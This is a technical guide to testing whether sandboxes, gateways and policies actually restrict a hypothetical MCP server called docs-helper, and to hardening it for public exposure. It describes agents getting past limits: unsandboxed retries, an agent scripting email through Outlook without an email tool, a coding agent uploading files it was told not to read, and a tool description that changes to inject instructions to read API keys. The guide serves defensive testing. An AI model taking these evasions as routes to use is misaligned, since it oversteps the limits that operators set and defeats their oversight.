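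The operator can test the change on real traffic before enforcing it. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains how an administrator can set a single policy to LOG_ONLY while the others stay in force. The service then counts the requests whose outcome the new policy would have changed. If the count stays at zero for a new prohibition, the policy wouldn't block current traffic. For a new permit, the changed requests are those it would let through, and the administrator can check whether all of them are intended.

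The service tests each trial policy against the active ones but not against other trial policies, so two changes that depend on each other may behave differently together than they did in testing. It can also miss some results, and it has a metric that tracks incomplete evaluations. Setting the whole engine to `LOG_ONLY` is a much bigger step, because the gateway then blocks nothing, not even requests that active policies forbid.

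### What to tell the agent

An agent can correct itself if it is told why a call failed. If docs-helper returns only "error", the agent may retry the same call or look for a more powerful tool, as agents did in the benchmark on over-privileged choices. If a directory is hidden, the agent may treat a file in it as missing and try to create it. Koda, an agent with its own sandbox layer, collects recent refusals from error messages and the system's audit log and shows them to the model. Microsoft's gateway returns a reason with each decision, for example that a tool isn't on the allowed list.

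The same information could help an attacker, or a model that keeps trying to finish its task, choose the next attempt, because a precise refusal shows where the limit lies. But keeping the limit secret gives little protection, since an agent can find most of it by trial and error, and a policy that relies on secrecy to be safe needs fixing anyway.

For docs-helper, a useful reply to the refused write would be that reports can go only in `/srv/docs/out`, that retrying won't help, and that the user can quote the request ID to the policy's owner. The allowed folder isn't secret, and the agent can act on the answer immediately. The agent doesn't need the full list of permitted hosts or the text of the rule, so the reply should leave them out. For a file outside `/srv/docs`, the wording should be the same whether or not the file exists. Otherwise, an agent could map the rest of the disk by requesting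 one path after another.

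## Testing that the limits hold

A deny log records only the refusals that happen to occur. To find out whether a limit works before an attacker tries it, an operator has to attempt something forbidden on purpose. This is a scope-violation test, and it passes only if three observations hold:

1. The caller gets a refusal.
2. The resource is unchanged when someone inspects it from outside the server.
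3. The deny log names the rule that should have refused the call.

Suppose a test program sends the hypothetical docs-helper a request to overwrite `/srv/docs/install.md`. The program hashes the file before and after the call, using an account that docs-helper doesn't control. It then looks up the request ID in the deny log to verify that the path check returned `default-deny`.

Each observation catches faults that the others miss. If docs-helper damaged the file and then returned an error, the caller would still see a refusal. If the gateway were set to record decisions without enforcing them, the log would contain the right rule even though the call went through. If the disk were full, the write would fail and leave the file unchanged even with a broken path check, and only the missing log entry would reveal the broken check.

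Reading a file doesn't change it, so read tests need a different second observation. The operator puts a random marker string in the forbidden file, then searches for it in docs-helper's replies, its reports and its outgoing requests.

### Pairing each forbidden case with a permitted one

A server that has crashed or whose policy has expired refuses every request, so it could pass a long list of tests that check only forbidden requests. The operator should therefore pair each forbidden request with a similar one that should succeed. If docs-helper refuses to read `/srv/docs/.env` but reads `/srv/docs/env.md`, the server is running and the rule about `.env` probably caused the refusal.

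| Limit | Forbidden case | Permitted neighbour | What should refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | read `/srv/docs-private/plan.md` | read `/srv/docs/install.md` | path check |
| Files | read `/srv/docs/.env` | read `/srv/docs/env.md` | path check |
| Files | read a link to `/srv/docs-private/plan.md` | read a link to `install.md` | path check |
| Files | write `/srv/docs/install.md` | write `/srv/docs/out/test.md` | path check |
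| Files | process opens `/srv/docs-private/plan.md` | process opens `/opt/docs-helper/start` | bubblewrap |
| Files | process deletes `/srv/docs/out/test.md` | process creates a file beside it | Landlock |
| Network | proxy request for `files.example.net:443` | proxy request for `api.github.com:443` | egress proxy |
| Network | connect to GitHub without the proxy | connect to the proxy's socket | network namespace |
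| Network | `POST /repos/acme/website/issues` | `POST /repos/acme/docs/issues` | egress proxy |
| GitHub | call `open_issue` for `acme/website` | call it for `acme/docs` | gateway |
| GitHub | call `close_issue` | call `read_file` | gateway |
| GitHub | 21st `open_issue` call in a day | 20th call | gateway's quota |

The table has 12 pairs, or 24 cases: 12 for files, six for the network and six for GitHub.

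Several rows seem to repeat each other because the limits overlap. When docs-helper's own path check refuses a request, the request never reaches bubblewrap, so the refusal doesn't show whether bubblewrap works. For the rows that begin with "process", and for the network rows, the launcher starts a small test program in docs-helper's place with the same sandbox options. The test program has no path check and makes its requests without going through the gateway. To look for access that nobody thought to test, an operator can also use ControlPlane's sandbox-probe, which runs inside an agent's sandbox and reports what it finds. Users can skip large folders to save time, but the tool may then miss sockets inside them.

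Two of the refusals leave no log entry, because neither bubblewrap nor the network namespace records anything. The test has to identify their cause another way. If the test program gets "no such file" for `plan.md` while the file is visible to an outside account, the sandbox must be hiding it.

Running the permitted cases against the real GitHub would open 21 issues in `acme/docs` and annoy the people who read them. The operator can instead run the table against a stand-in for GitHub that records every request, then open one real issue after each release to check the live connection. A person has to close that issue, since docs-helper can't.

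The tests may also be faulty. To check them, the operator can switch off one enforcement point at a time, on a test machine with no real data, and confirm that the tests for that point fail. With the path check off, docs-helper would read `.env`, so that test should fail. Bubblewrap would still hide `/srv/docs-private` from it, but that test should fail too because the path check's log entry would be missing.

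### Why a model's refusal isn't evidence

Asking the agent to read a forbidden file doesn't test the enforcement point if the model declines, because the model then makes no tool call to refuse. The result shows only how one model responded to one prompt. Different wording could produce the call, as the prompt in Anthropic's phishing exercise did.

Most of the tests should therefore leave the model out. A test client can send the exact `tools/call` message to the gateway or directly to docs-helper. This makes the tests repeatable and covers requests that a well-behaved model would never make.

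A few tests should still go through the agent, because its commands may take a different route from the test client's. In Claude Code, for example, users can type shell commands at a `!` prompt, but Anthropic's documentation warns that these usually run outside the sandbox, so a probe typed there doesn't test it. Testers should ask Claude to run the probe instead. One documented probe tries to create a file called `sandbox-probe` in the user's home directory, which should fail unless the sandbox allows writing there. If Claude declines to run the probe, the sandbox hasn't been tested and the tester needs to try again.

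Instructions to a model also can't control software that acts without it. Roy and Narang, in *AI Agent Governance*, describe how a researcher called Cereblab tested Grok Build, a command-line coding agent, in July 2026 by planting fake secrets in a code repository and intercepting the program's traffic. The program was uploading the repository, including the fake secrets, in the background while the agent worked. In a follow-up test, the upload included files that the agent had been told not to read. The model may have obeyed that instruction, since the surrounding program packaged the files.

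When one recording ended, the program had sent about 5.1 GiB from a 12 GB repository and was still uploading. Turning off the "Improve the model" setting didn't prevent the upload. According to Cereblab, whole-repository uploads stopped on 13 July after a change on the company's servers. Roy and Narang wrote their article for Docker, which sells sandboxes, but Cereblab's evidence came from recorded traffic and doesn't depend on Docker's products. A tester who had only questioned the agent or read its record of actions would probably have missed the upload.

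### Policies that aren't in force

A correct policy gives no protection if the software doesn't apply it. In September 2026, GitHub released a validator for the settings file that companies use to control Copilot, its coding assistant. Convective's *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?* quotes GitHub's explanation that malformed JSON and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced".

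**Settings that don't load.** A validator can find errors in a settings file, but it can't show that an agent has loaded it. Convective, a consultancy, advises starting a new agent session after every change and checking which rules it loaded. In Claude Code, `/status` lists the sources of the current settings, and the Config tab under `/sandbox` shows the resulting limits.

According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026), Copilot fetches the company's settings when a user signs in and refreshes them every hour. A test run in an already open session ten minutes after a policy change might therefore be testing the old policy.

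Some settings load correctly but have no effect. Claude Code can hide the secret part of a credentials file if the user supplies a pattern that matches it. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code skips the entry by default, which on Linux leaves the real file readable. To check, the user can ask Claude to print the file in a sandboxed command and look for a placeholder in place of the secret. Trying this with a fake secret first is safer, because a failed test would put the real one in the model's context. Anthropic recommends blocking the whole file if the pattern might miss a secret.

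On Linux, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed if bubblewrap or a relay program called socat is missing, unless an administrator sets `failIfUnavailable` to true. To test that setting, an administrator can turn it on, remove bubblewrap from a test machine and confirm that Claude Code won't start. Docs-helper's launcher needs the same test. According to Convective, the sandbox that GitHub added to the Copilot app in September 2026 already returns an error when a dependency is missing.

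**An unsandboxed retry.** When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. The user normally sees a prompt, and Anthropic tells testers to decline it, since a successful retry would make a working sandbox look broken. There may be no prompt, though. If the user has a rule such as `Bash(curl *)`, which lets Claude run `curl` without asking, the same rule approves the retry. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false turns off these retries. An administrator who wants Claude Code to fail closed in both cases can set:

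```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

Programs on the `excludedCommands` list still run outside the sandbox. To test an entry, a user can have Claude, in Manual mode, run a command that the entry should cover and that has some effect, such as starting a container. If the command would run outside the sandbox, Claude Code titles its prompt "Bash command (unsandboxed)".

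None of these settings restricts docs-helper, because Anthropic leaves MCP servers outside the sandbox for shell commands. Probes run in Claude's shell therefore do not test the server. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* gives a command for starting an MCP server inside the separate sandbox runtime, and an operator who uses it has to run the probes inside that runtime.

An administrator can replace Claude Code's built-in proxy to inspect traffic. Claude Code's lists of allowed and denied domains don't apply to traffic through the replacement, so the new proxy has to do all the filtering. The lists remain in the settings file, where a reviewer could easily assume that they still work. Claude Code has separate proxy ports for web traffic and for SOCKS, and commands can use either. If the administrator replaces only one proxy, the lists apply only to traffic through the other. The operator should request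 a forbidden host through both.

**Routes that skip the gateway.** At a conference in Toronto, Michael Forrester of Accenture told a story about an employee who wanted an agent to send an email. The company hadn't given the agent an email tool, so the agent wrote a script and sent the message through Outlook with the employee's access. Greenberg concludes in *Your Agent Has a Side Door* that testers should start from an action instead of a list of tools. For each way the agent could perform that action, they should write down whose identity the agent would use with the outside service.

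An agent might open an issue in `acme/website` through docs-helper, a shell with GitHub's command-line tool, a browser where the user is already signed in, or another token in its environment. The gateway checks only the docs-helper route. The operator has to try all four and look on GitHub for a new issue after each attempt.

Greenberg would have the outside service decide whether to allow access, since every route the agent could take ends there. This is difficult when the agent uses the employee's login, because a service such as GitHub can't block the agent without also blocking the employee. Giving the agent its own account solves this, as long as the agent can't reach the employee's browser session or tokens.

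Some limits apply only in certain versions of a product. According to GitHub (2026), Copilot's controls on skipping permission prompts cover only its interactive clients. Convective notes that the Copilot app's sandbox doesn't extend to cloud sessions or remote hosts. The operator should list every place where the agent can run and repeat the tests in each.

### AgentBound against malicious servers

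Bühler and colleagues, who generated the manifests described earlier, also tested the part of AgentBound that enforces them. That part runs each server in a Docker container with only the approved folders and environment variables, and uses firewall rules to block unapproved network addresses.

The researchers first wrote a server that tried to steal an SSH key and ran it in three set-ups. Without a sandbox, it sent the key out. With only the network blocked, it read the key but couldn't send it. With the full sandbox, it couldn't read the key. The run without a sandbox showed that the attack worked, so the sandbox must have stopped it in the other two. The second run tested the network limit, which the third couldn't do because the file limit stopped the attack first.

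The next test used 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound stopped nine of the attacks. In one, a Google Maps server switched to a different host while running, and the firewall blocked it. In another, a weather tool's description changed after the third call to include an instruction to read a configuration file containing API keys. A reviewer who tried the tool once or twice before approving it would have seen nothing wrong, but the file limit applied regardless of the description.

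Five attacks got through:

- A server for telling the time had a description that made the model redirect cryptocurrency transfers made through a different server. Those transfers still used a permitted service.
- A server that needed its database had a flaw that let attackers alter its queries.
- Two attacks injected prompts that affected only the model.
- One exploited a flaw in a server's own logic without touching files, the network or other system resources.

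Bühler and colleagues conclude that AgentBound stopped every attack that targeted system resources and exceeded the permitted limits. This is nearly true by definition, because an attack that stays within the limits doesn't count as a failure. Still, AgentBound's nine successes show that the firewall and the file limits worked on code the researchers hadn't written. A bug in either could have let some of those attacks through. One of the nine is a server that combines several kinds of attack, only some of which AgentBound can prevent.

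The researchers built AgentBound, ran the tests and judged the results. They wrote the manifests for ten of the 14 servers during testing, and one tester approved the specific folders and addresses. A hurried user might have approved a larger folder and gotten worse results.

AgentBound downloads and installs a server's package before it applies the network limits, and package installers can run code from the package. Tests that begin once the server is ready would miss anything that happened during installation. An operator can close this gap by installing packages beforehand in a separate container with no private files or credentials.

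This kind of sandbox adds little delay. Bühler and colleagues timed four common operations: reading a file, writing a file, reading an environment variable and fetching a web page. The sandbox added an average of 0.6 milliseconds on a Mac and 0.29 on a Debian Linux machine. Across five servers, it added 89 to 321 milliseconds to startup on the Mac and 181 to 433 on Debian, excluding package downloads. A server usually starts once per session, so few users would notice the startup delay.

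### 27,025 rejected tool names

Metere proposed that a host check a server's signed statement and a closed list of tools before calling the server, and tested this design in two ways. Metere both built and evaluated the software, and works for Enclawed, the company that makes it.

The first method was a suite of 48 tests, 20 of them adversarial. It resembles the docs-helper table. The tests use a simulated network that counts calls, which would reveal any call the host refused but still sent. Each forged statement differs from a valid one in a single respect, such as a missing signature or an expired key, and the test checks that the right rule rejected it. The suite also includes permitted cases. The host accepted both valid statements and rejected all 12 invalid ones. It also accepted the two permitted tool names and rejected 31 imitations without making any network calls for them.

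The adversarial tests also found a bug in an earlier version of the software, which accepted a valid signed statement even when it came from a host the signer hadn't listed. Metere fixed this by making the software compare the server's address with the signed list.

The second method used a small language model, llama3.2, to generate attacks over 1,500 rounds for each of the two checks. It produced 27,025 different tool names that weren't on the list and 14,378 forged statements that the software could read. The host rejected all of them.

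These results add less than the suite's, although the numbers look more impressive. The host accepts a tool name only if it matches an entry exactly, so thousands of wrong names test the same comparison. The model had no trusted signing key, so it had no realistic way to produce a valid signature. Metere acknowledges that the results don't measure a probability of refusal, but calls them "full coverage", which goes too far for a finite set of names. The better argument is that anyone can read the short piece of code that compares the names. The bug in the earlier version came from a missing check, and finding it took a test designed to look for that check.

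Metere also ran the software against Google's live Gmail server. The host forwarded a permitted call and refused a forbidden one before sending anything. The program that generates attacks reports a failure if it can't reach its language model, a safeguard worth copying in any automated test because a run with no attacks would otherwise look like a perfect score.

### What a clean run says about the failure rate

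Statistics can put an upper limit on the failure rate after a series of clean tests, under certain conditions. Let p be the chance that any one trial ends in a violation. The chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The bound is about 1% after 300 clean trials and nearly 10% after 30.

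The trials have to be independent and resemble the situations the operator cares about. Sending the same forbidden path to the same path check 300 times counts as only one trial, because the check gives the same answer each time. The formula is more useful for faults that occur at random. If docs-helper's launcher sometimes started the server before the firewall was ready, the operator could restart the server 300 times under realistic conditions and try a forbidden connection each time. If every attempt failed, the operator could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of starts had the fault.

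Even that bound can be too weak for a limit that attackers will test repeatedly. Suppose a model refused 300 harmful requests in a row. Its failure rate could still be 1%, and an attacker who made 100 independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A bigger problem is that attackers don't choose paths at random. The flaw in Anthropic's filesystem server described earlier affected only paths that began with the permitted folder's name but led outside that folder, such as `/srv/docs-private` when the permitted folder was `/srv/docs`. Suppose one in 100,000 randomly chosen paths had this form. A test with 300 random paths would have a 99.7% chance of missing the flaw. The operator would correctly conclude that the check failed on fewer than 1% of random paths, but an attacker who knew about the flaw could exploit it on the first attempt.

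The choice of cases matters more than their number. The docs-helper table has only 12 forbidden cases, but the first would catch this flaw because it tests a forbidden folder next to a permitted one with a similar name. Good cases come from the edges of each rule, from flaws found in other servers, and from people who didn't write the code. Whenever someone finds a new flaw, the operator should add a test for it and keep that test after the fix.

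If a forbidden action succeeds in a test, the operator has to find the cause instead of calculating a new failure rate, because one success may be enough for an attacker.

### When to rerun the tests

The full table takes a few minutes to run once it is scripted, so the operator can rerun it after every change to the policy, docs-helper, its token, the gateway, the proxy or the operating system. Convective gives the same advice and warns that a tool update can quietly stop a rule from applying.

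An update can also invalidate the test. Before version 2.1.260 of Claude Code, turning off unsandboxed retries also put commands typed at the `!` prompt inside the sandbox. Since that version, most sessions have run those commands outside it. A tester who followed old notes and typed the probes at the `!` prompt would now see them succeed and might report a broken sandbox, even though the limits on Claude's own commands still worked.

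Some changes happen without any action by the operator. On 22 October 2026, Copilot features that a company had left unconfigured, including MCP servers, began to follow the company's global default. Whoever runs a remote server can change its code at any time, and an employee may install a new command-line tool that gives the agent another route to GitHub. Running the tests on a schedule, perhaps every night, limits how long such a change can go unnoticed.

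The operator should also run six cases each time docs-helper starts, before it accepts any work. Testing one forbidden file, one forbidden host and one forbidden repository, each with its permitted neighbour, would be enough to catch a missing sandbox or a policy that hadn't loaded. If any case gives the wrong result, the launcher should stop the server and alert the policy's owner.

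## Stricter requirements for servers exposed to the internet

Until now, everyone who called the hypothetical docs-helper worked for acme, the company that runs it. Suppose acme gives it a public web address so that customers can use it too. Docs-helper is then internet-exposed, meaning anyone on the internet can open a connection to it.

A server's exposure to inbound connections is separate from its outbound access. On an employee's laptop, docs-helper can connect to GitHub although no outsider can connect to docs-helper. A public server that converts units has to accept connections from outsiders but doesn't need to connect to anything itself. An egress proxy doesn't stop strangers from calling a server, and a firewall that blocks inbound connections doesn't stop a server from sending files out.

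A server that is exposed to the internet and can also reach private systems can give outsiders a route into those systems. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* describes servers that require no login from callers but use stored credentials to reach the systems behind them. A stranger can use those credentials without seeing them. Request forgery opens a similar route. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a researcher's account of one such flaw, which Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, France's digital agency DINUM and an Indonesian city all fixed in their MCP servers.

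### What changes when anyone can connect

An attacker who writes their own client can send `tools/call` messages directly to an exposed server, without having to persuade a model. They can choose every argument and repeat the call thousands of times. Approval prompts and the model's own refusals offer no protection against this, because both happen on the caller's side of the connection.

The server must also prevent each customer organisation, or tenant, from seeing another tenant's data. A local docs-helper can rely on the user's operating-system account for this, but a public one may serve every tenant from the same process.

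Keeping the server's address secret doesn't protect it for long. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) found public MCP servers through eleven sources, including public logs of new web certificates. If acme obtained a certificate for `mcp.acme.example`, the name would appear in those logs. Wiz notes that all MCP servers use the same handshake, so one generic client can scan any of them.

Some servers are exposed to the internet by accident. A server that listens on `127.0.0.1` accepts connections only from its own machine, while one that listens on `0.0.0.0` accepts them from every network the machine is on. Several hosting platforms also give each new program a public address and leave it to the developer to add a login. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* describes a server called mac-bridge, apparently on someone's personal laptop, that was reachable through a VPN service's public endpoint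 and offered a command shell and access to the clipboard.

### How many servers are open

Four measurements from 2026 give very different figures, partly because they counted different things. Censys, which scans the whole internet, completed the handshake with each server and read its list of tools but didn't call any of them. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried the handshake on 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected machines. Padilla tried it on the addresses from the eleven sources and recorded which servers required credentials for tool calls. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined source code for settings that would leave a server open, without contacting any running server.

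| Source | Date | Servers | Open without a login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | scan of 28 April | 12,520 | not reported |
| Zhou and colleagues | paper of May | 7,973 | 3,233 (40.55%) |
| Padilla | scan of 21 July | 464 | 106 (22.8%) |
| *Same Name, Different Server* | paper of September | 14,353 (code only) | 6.83%, by their settings |

Censys's total passed 21,000 by 6 May. Censys had started collecting only on 24 April, so much of the increase probably came from servers that already existed. The total also includes some honeypots, decoys that defenders set up to study attackers. Censys judged that one server that seemed to expose a company's production keys was most likely a decoy or a test.

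Padilla's headline figure is that 91.8% of the 414 servers tested in depth lacked OAuth, which is much higher than the figure in the table. But a server without OAuth may still require an API key or a fixed token. Some of the fixed tokens were useless because they were predictable or empty, but Padilla doesn't say how many.

The shares found by Zhou and Padilla are probably too high for public MCP servers as a whole, because both studies counted a server only if it answered the handshake properly and so could miss servers that immediately reject unknown clients. The code scan flagged nearly one server in ten, but 29% of those flags were wrong, and the 6.83% figure accounts for this. Even a correct flag doesn't show that anyone runs the server on a public address.

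Some open servers don't need a login, such as those that provide public weather data. Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a customer database meant for a company's internal use, and anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers.

So in spring 2026 at least about 3,000 public servers offered their tools to anyone, and an unknown but probably small share held something valuable. Later counts will need new methods, because Zhou and colleagues recognised servers by the opening handshake and the session header, and the July 2026 revision removes both, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Scanners can instead use the new `server/discover` request, which every server that follows the revision has to answer.

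### What MCP requires for logins

The July 2026 revision of *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) still makes authorization optional, so a public server with no login can comply with MCP. HTTP servers that support authorization "should" follow the document's OAuth rules, while local servers that communicate through standard input and output should take credentials from their environment instead.

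If docs-helper does follow the rules, a customer's first call goes like this:

1. The customer's client calls docs-helper without a token. Docs-helper answers with 401, the HTTP code for a missing or invalid login, and says where to find its login details.
2. The client reads those details and learns which login server to use.
3. The customer logs in there and approves certain scopes. The client receives an access token issued for docs-helper's address.
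4. The client sends the token with every request, and docs-helper checks it each time.

In the last step, docs-helper has to check that the token is genuine, current and meant for docs-helper. Without the last of these checks, another server that received a customer's token could use it to call docs-helper in the customer's name. Servers also must not "accept or transit any other tokens", so docs-helper can't pass the customer's token on to GitHub. If a token is valid but lacks the scope for a tool, docs-helper should answer with 403 and name the missing scope.

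OAuth is easy to get wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Flaws in how new clients register themselves affected 96.6% of the servers. The 119 aren't typical of the 2,428 OAuth servers in the study, because the researchers could test only servers that let new clients register themselves and had to leave out 316 with strict company access controls.

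The July revision deprecates that kind of registration in favor of having clients identify themselves by a web address where the login server can read their details. But deprecated features stay in the specification for at least twelve months, so many servers will probably keep the old method for some time.

### Keeping tenants apart

A login establishes who is calling, but the server still has to check what that caller may see. The MCP Server Security Standard's *MCP-AUTHZ-01 — OAuth Token Delegation* gives a test in which user A opens their own record and then tries to open one belonging to user B, which must fail.

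Docs-helper would currently fail that test because its policy lets it read everything under `/srv/docs`, including the reports in `/srv/docs/out`. That was harmless when all the reports belonged to acme, but on a public server, one customer could read another's reports.

The July revision adds two ways for one customer's data to reach another. MCP no longer has sessions, so a server that needs to keep state between calls gives the client a handle, which the client sends back as an ordinary argument. The server has to check that the handle belongs to the caller, or one customer could use another's. Servers also have to mark certain results, including lists of tools and the contents of MCP resources, as public or private. Shared caches may store public results, so a private result marked public by mistake could reach the wrong customer.

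### The MCP Server Security Standard

The MCP Server Security Standard is a volunteer project that aims to define which controls a server needs in each setting and how to prove they are in place. Its *Deployment Profiles* (2025) describes six settings: local development, a team server, an internet-facing server, a server with high-value tools, a research sandbox and a gateway. It assigns local development to Level 1 and internet-facing servers to Level 3, the highest of three levels. The table combines that document with the standard's pages on individual controls.

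| Area | Local use | Added for internet-facing use |
|---|---|---|
| Files | path check limited to the project folder | operating-system sandbox (recommended) |
| Network | URL checks, if the server fetches web pages | encrypted connections, outbound allowlist |
| Authorisation | the user's operating-system account | login for each user, scope for each tool, rules for each resource |
| Logging | secrets removed from logs | full audit log that names users, monitored day and night |
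| Isolation | the user's own privileges | container without root, system call filter, limits on CPU and memory |

An internet-facing server also needs a limit on how often each client can send requests, a plan for security incidents, and at least one penetration test a year, in which hired testers try to break in.

The core text, MCP Server Security Standard (2025), accepts five kinds of evidence: source code, configuration, build products such as container images, observed behaviour, and written procedures. The evidence must match the version being assessed, and someone else must be able to confirm it. An assessor records one of four results for each control.

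Docs-helper's path check would pass if the assessor had the code and saw it reject a forbidden path. The list of permitted commands would be "not applicable" because docs-helper isn't allowed to start other programs, and the assessor must record that reason. The login control is also "not applicable" while docs-helper runs locally. If acme put the server online without adding a login, that result would change to "fail", even if the code stayed the same.

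"Manual review" is for cases that need a person's judgement, and the assessor has to settle each one before the server can achieve a level. Under the login control, for example, a server should use the user's own credentials to act on other systems, but docs-helper opens issues with acme's GitHub token because customers have no access to `acme/docs`. The assessor would have to decide whether the gateway's checks on each caller make up for this.

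Missing evidence also counts as a failure. This strict rule is a good one, because an operator who can't show that a limit works usually doesn't know whether it does. But the rule accepts a settings file as evidence, and software sometimes ignores its settings. For any limit on what a server can reach, an assessor should therefore insist on seeing a forbidden request refused.

The standard's pages number its levels inconsistently. The core text has three levels, but two later documents, MCP Server Security Standard's *Control Level Mapping* (2026) and MCP Server Security Standard's *Compliance Levels* (2026), have four, because the step from the old Level 1 to Level 2 added 14 controls and the next step added only three. The deployment profiles still use the old three-level numbering. The home page, MCP Server Security Standard (2026), numbers the six profiles L1 to L6, which adds to the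 confusion.

Level 3 used to include every control, but the four-level system moved the file sandbox, outbound filtering, system call filtering and resource limits to Level 4. An operator who looked up "internet-facing" in the profiles, found Level 3 and then took the controls from the newer mapping would put a server online without those four.

The pages on individual controls don't settle which level each control belongs to. In MCP Server Security Standard, the file sandbox's own page labels it Level 2 and only recommends it, while the mapping puts it at Level 4. The standard's *MCP-NET-02 — Egress Traffic Filtering* is labeled Level 4 but says further down that filtering is mandatory for Level 3 and for internet-facing systems. The mapping lists 24 controls and the home page 23, because nobody has yet written the control on runtime monitoring.

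Operators should also be careful with the examples. The sample outbound allowlist includes `*.amazonaws.com` for storage and database services. Anyone can rent storage there, so a server with that rule could upload files to an attacker's account, as happened with Claude Cowork. The sample Python filter replaces the language's connection function inside the server itself, so a compromised server could undo the change. As printed, the filter also loses track of the connection it should open, so even permitted requests would fail.

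Ecosyste.ms' *MCP Server Security Standard (MSSS)* (2026) reproduces the project's front page, which lists one adopter, a directory of MCP servers called MCP-Hub. The project began on 15 January 2026, and its last recorded change was on 12 March. A second version was planned for the spring and a stable one for the end of the year. SkillsIndex's *mcp-server-security-standard* classed the project as stale six months after the last change.

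The standard is still a useful checklist, especially for its evidence rules and tests. A claim that a server "meets Level 3" gives little information unless it includes the version and a list of the controls.

### Other guidance

The standard is voluntary, as are most related documents, including the NSA's May 2026 paper on MCP. The paper's recommendations on sandboxes and outbound filtering match measures that appear only at Level 4 in the standard's four-level version.

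*MCP Server Security*, from Maryland's IT department (DoIT), is guidance for state staff on evaluating, approving and operating MCP servers. Staff may need approval for a server that runs only on their desktop. The guidance explains that such a server can read the user's files and environment variables, and that a browser-based agent may be able to use websites where the user is already logged in.

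OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes poor token handling and weak authentication among the risk categories in its MCP Top 10. The standard links its controls to the categories in that list.

These documents also treat internet exposure differently. The standard has a profile for public servers, which gives their operators the most specific list of requirements, but it is the least established of these sources. The MCP specification distinguishes HTTP from standard input and output, which does not separate public servers from private ones, because an HTTP server may be reachable only inside a company. Maryland's guidance refers to desktop and browser use.

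### Making docs-helper public

Acme first decides which tools customers need. If they only need to read public documentation, acme can offer `read_file` alone, on a separate server with no GitHub token and no outbound network access. A stranger who took over that server would gain little. The rest of this example assumes that customers also need to save reports and open issues.

The limits on what docs-helper can reach stay the same. The policy needs a new part for callers, shown here in the invented format:

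```yaml
# Illustration: added to docs-helper's policy
inbound:
  address: https://mcp.acme.example/docs-helper
  login_server: https://login.acme.example
  without_login: refuse
  scopes:
    read_file: docs.read
    write_report: reports.write
    open_issue: issues.create
  quotas_per_user:
    all_tools: {calls: 60, per: minute}
    open_issue: {calls: 3, per: day}
```

The old limit of 20 issues a day still applies to all customers combined. On its own, it would let one caller use up the day's allowance and lock out the other customers.

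To separate the tenants, acme can run one docs-helper process for each customer. For a customer called North, the last folder option in the bubblewrap command becomes:

```
--bind /srv/docs/out/north /srv/docs/out
```

Inside that sandbox, `/srv/docs/out` contains only North's reports, so the file rules in the policy don't have to change. A bug in docs-helper's code can't reveal another customer's reports, because the process can't access them. The gateway now has to send each call to the right process, which it should choose by the customer's name in the login token, never by an argument in the call. With thousands of customers, separate processes may cost too much, so acme would have to rely on checks in docs-helper's code or its database.

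| | Local docs-helper | Change for the public version |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | one known user | login, scopes and quotas for each user |
| Policy | one folder for reports | one folder and one process for each customer |
| Policy | launcher may supply the GitHub token | only the egress proxy holds it |
| Logs | user, agent and request | also the customer, source address, client program and failed logins |
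| Tests | run inside the company | also run from a machine outside its network |
| Sign-off | policy's owner and a second person | also the security team, after a penetration test |

The alerts need a new baseline, because scanners probe a public address all day and their refused calls would hide anything important. Acme should count calls refused before login separately and alert only when they rise sharply. It should still alert every time a logged-in customer's process tries to reach an unlisted host.

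Seven new pairs join the scope-violation tests:

| Forbidden case | Permitted neighbour |
|---|---|
| call without a token | call with a valid token |
| token issued for another server | token issued for docs-helper |
| expired token | current token |
| North's user asks for a report that only South has | North's user asks for one of North's reports |
| `open_issue` with only the `docs.read` scope | `read_file` with the same token |
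| user's fourth issue in a day | user's third issue |
| connection from outside straight to a docs-helper process | connection from outside to the gateway |

The last pair is easy to forget. If a docs-helper process also listens on a public address, callers can bypass the gateway and its login, scopes and quotas.

Before signing off, the security team should see the results of all the tests and the penetration test, and know whom to call if something goes wrong at night. It should also know how to take the public address offline without stopping the internal server. The standard recommends a new assessment every twelve months and after any significant change. Docs-helper's policy already has an expiry date, so acme can set it to the date of the next assessment.

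### Local servers that read hostile text

Treating a local server as the safer case may seem wrong, because it can also be exposed to the internet through the content it reads. A local docs-helper, for example, reads pages that outsiders may have written, and a hidden instruction in one of them can steer the agent that calls it.

The objection is right about what the server can reach. The standard's profile for local development tells developers to run the server with their own privileges. It lists accidental file access, command injection, leaked credentials and malicious packages as the main threats, but doesn't mention prompt injection. Harm also doesn't require inbound connections. In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation reached outside systems through a service they were allowed to use.

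Attackers still reach the tools on a public server differently from those on a laptop with one user. Hidden text works only if an agent reads it and the model follows it, and the attacker usually can't see the result or adjust the next attempt. A stranger who calls a public server directly chooses the exact request, sees the answer and can try again immediately. Logins, tenant separation and quotas for each caller address these direct calls, and would add little on the laptop.

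The file sandbox, the egress proxy and the narrow GitHub token protect against both. Docs-helper should therefore have all three from its first day on an employee's laptop, even though the standard's newer version requires the sandbox and the proxy only at Level 4.
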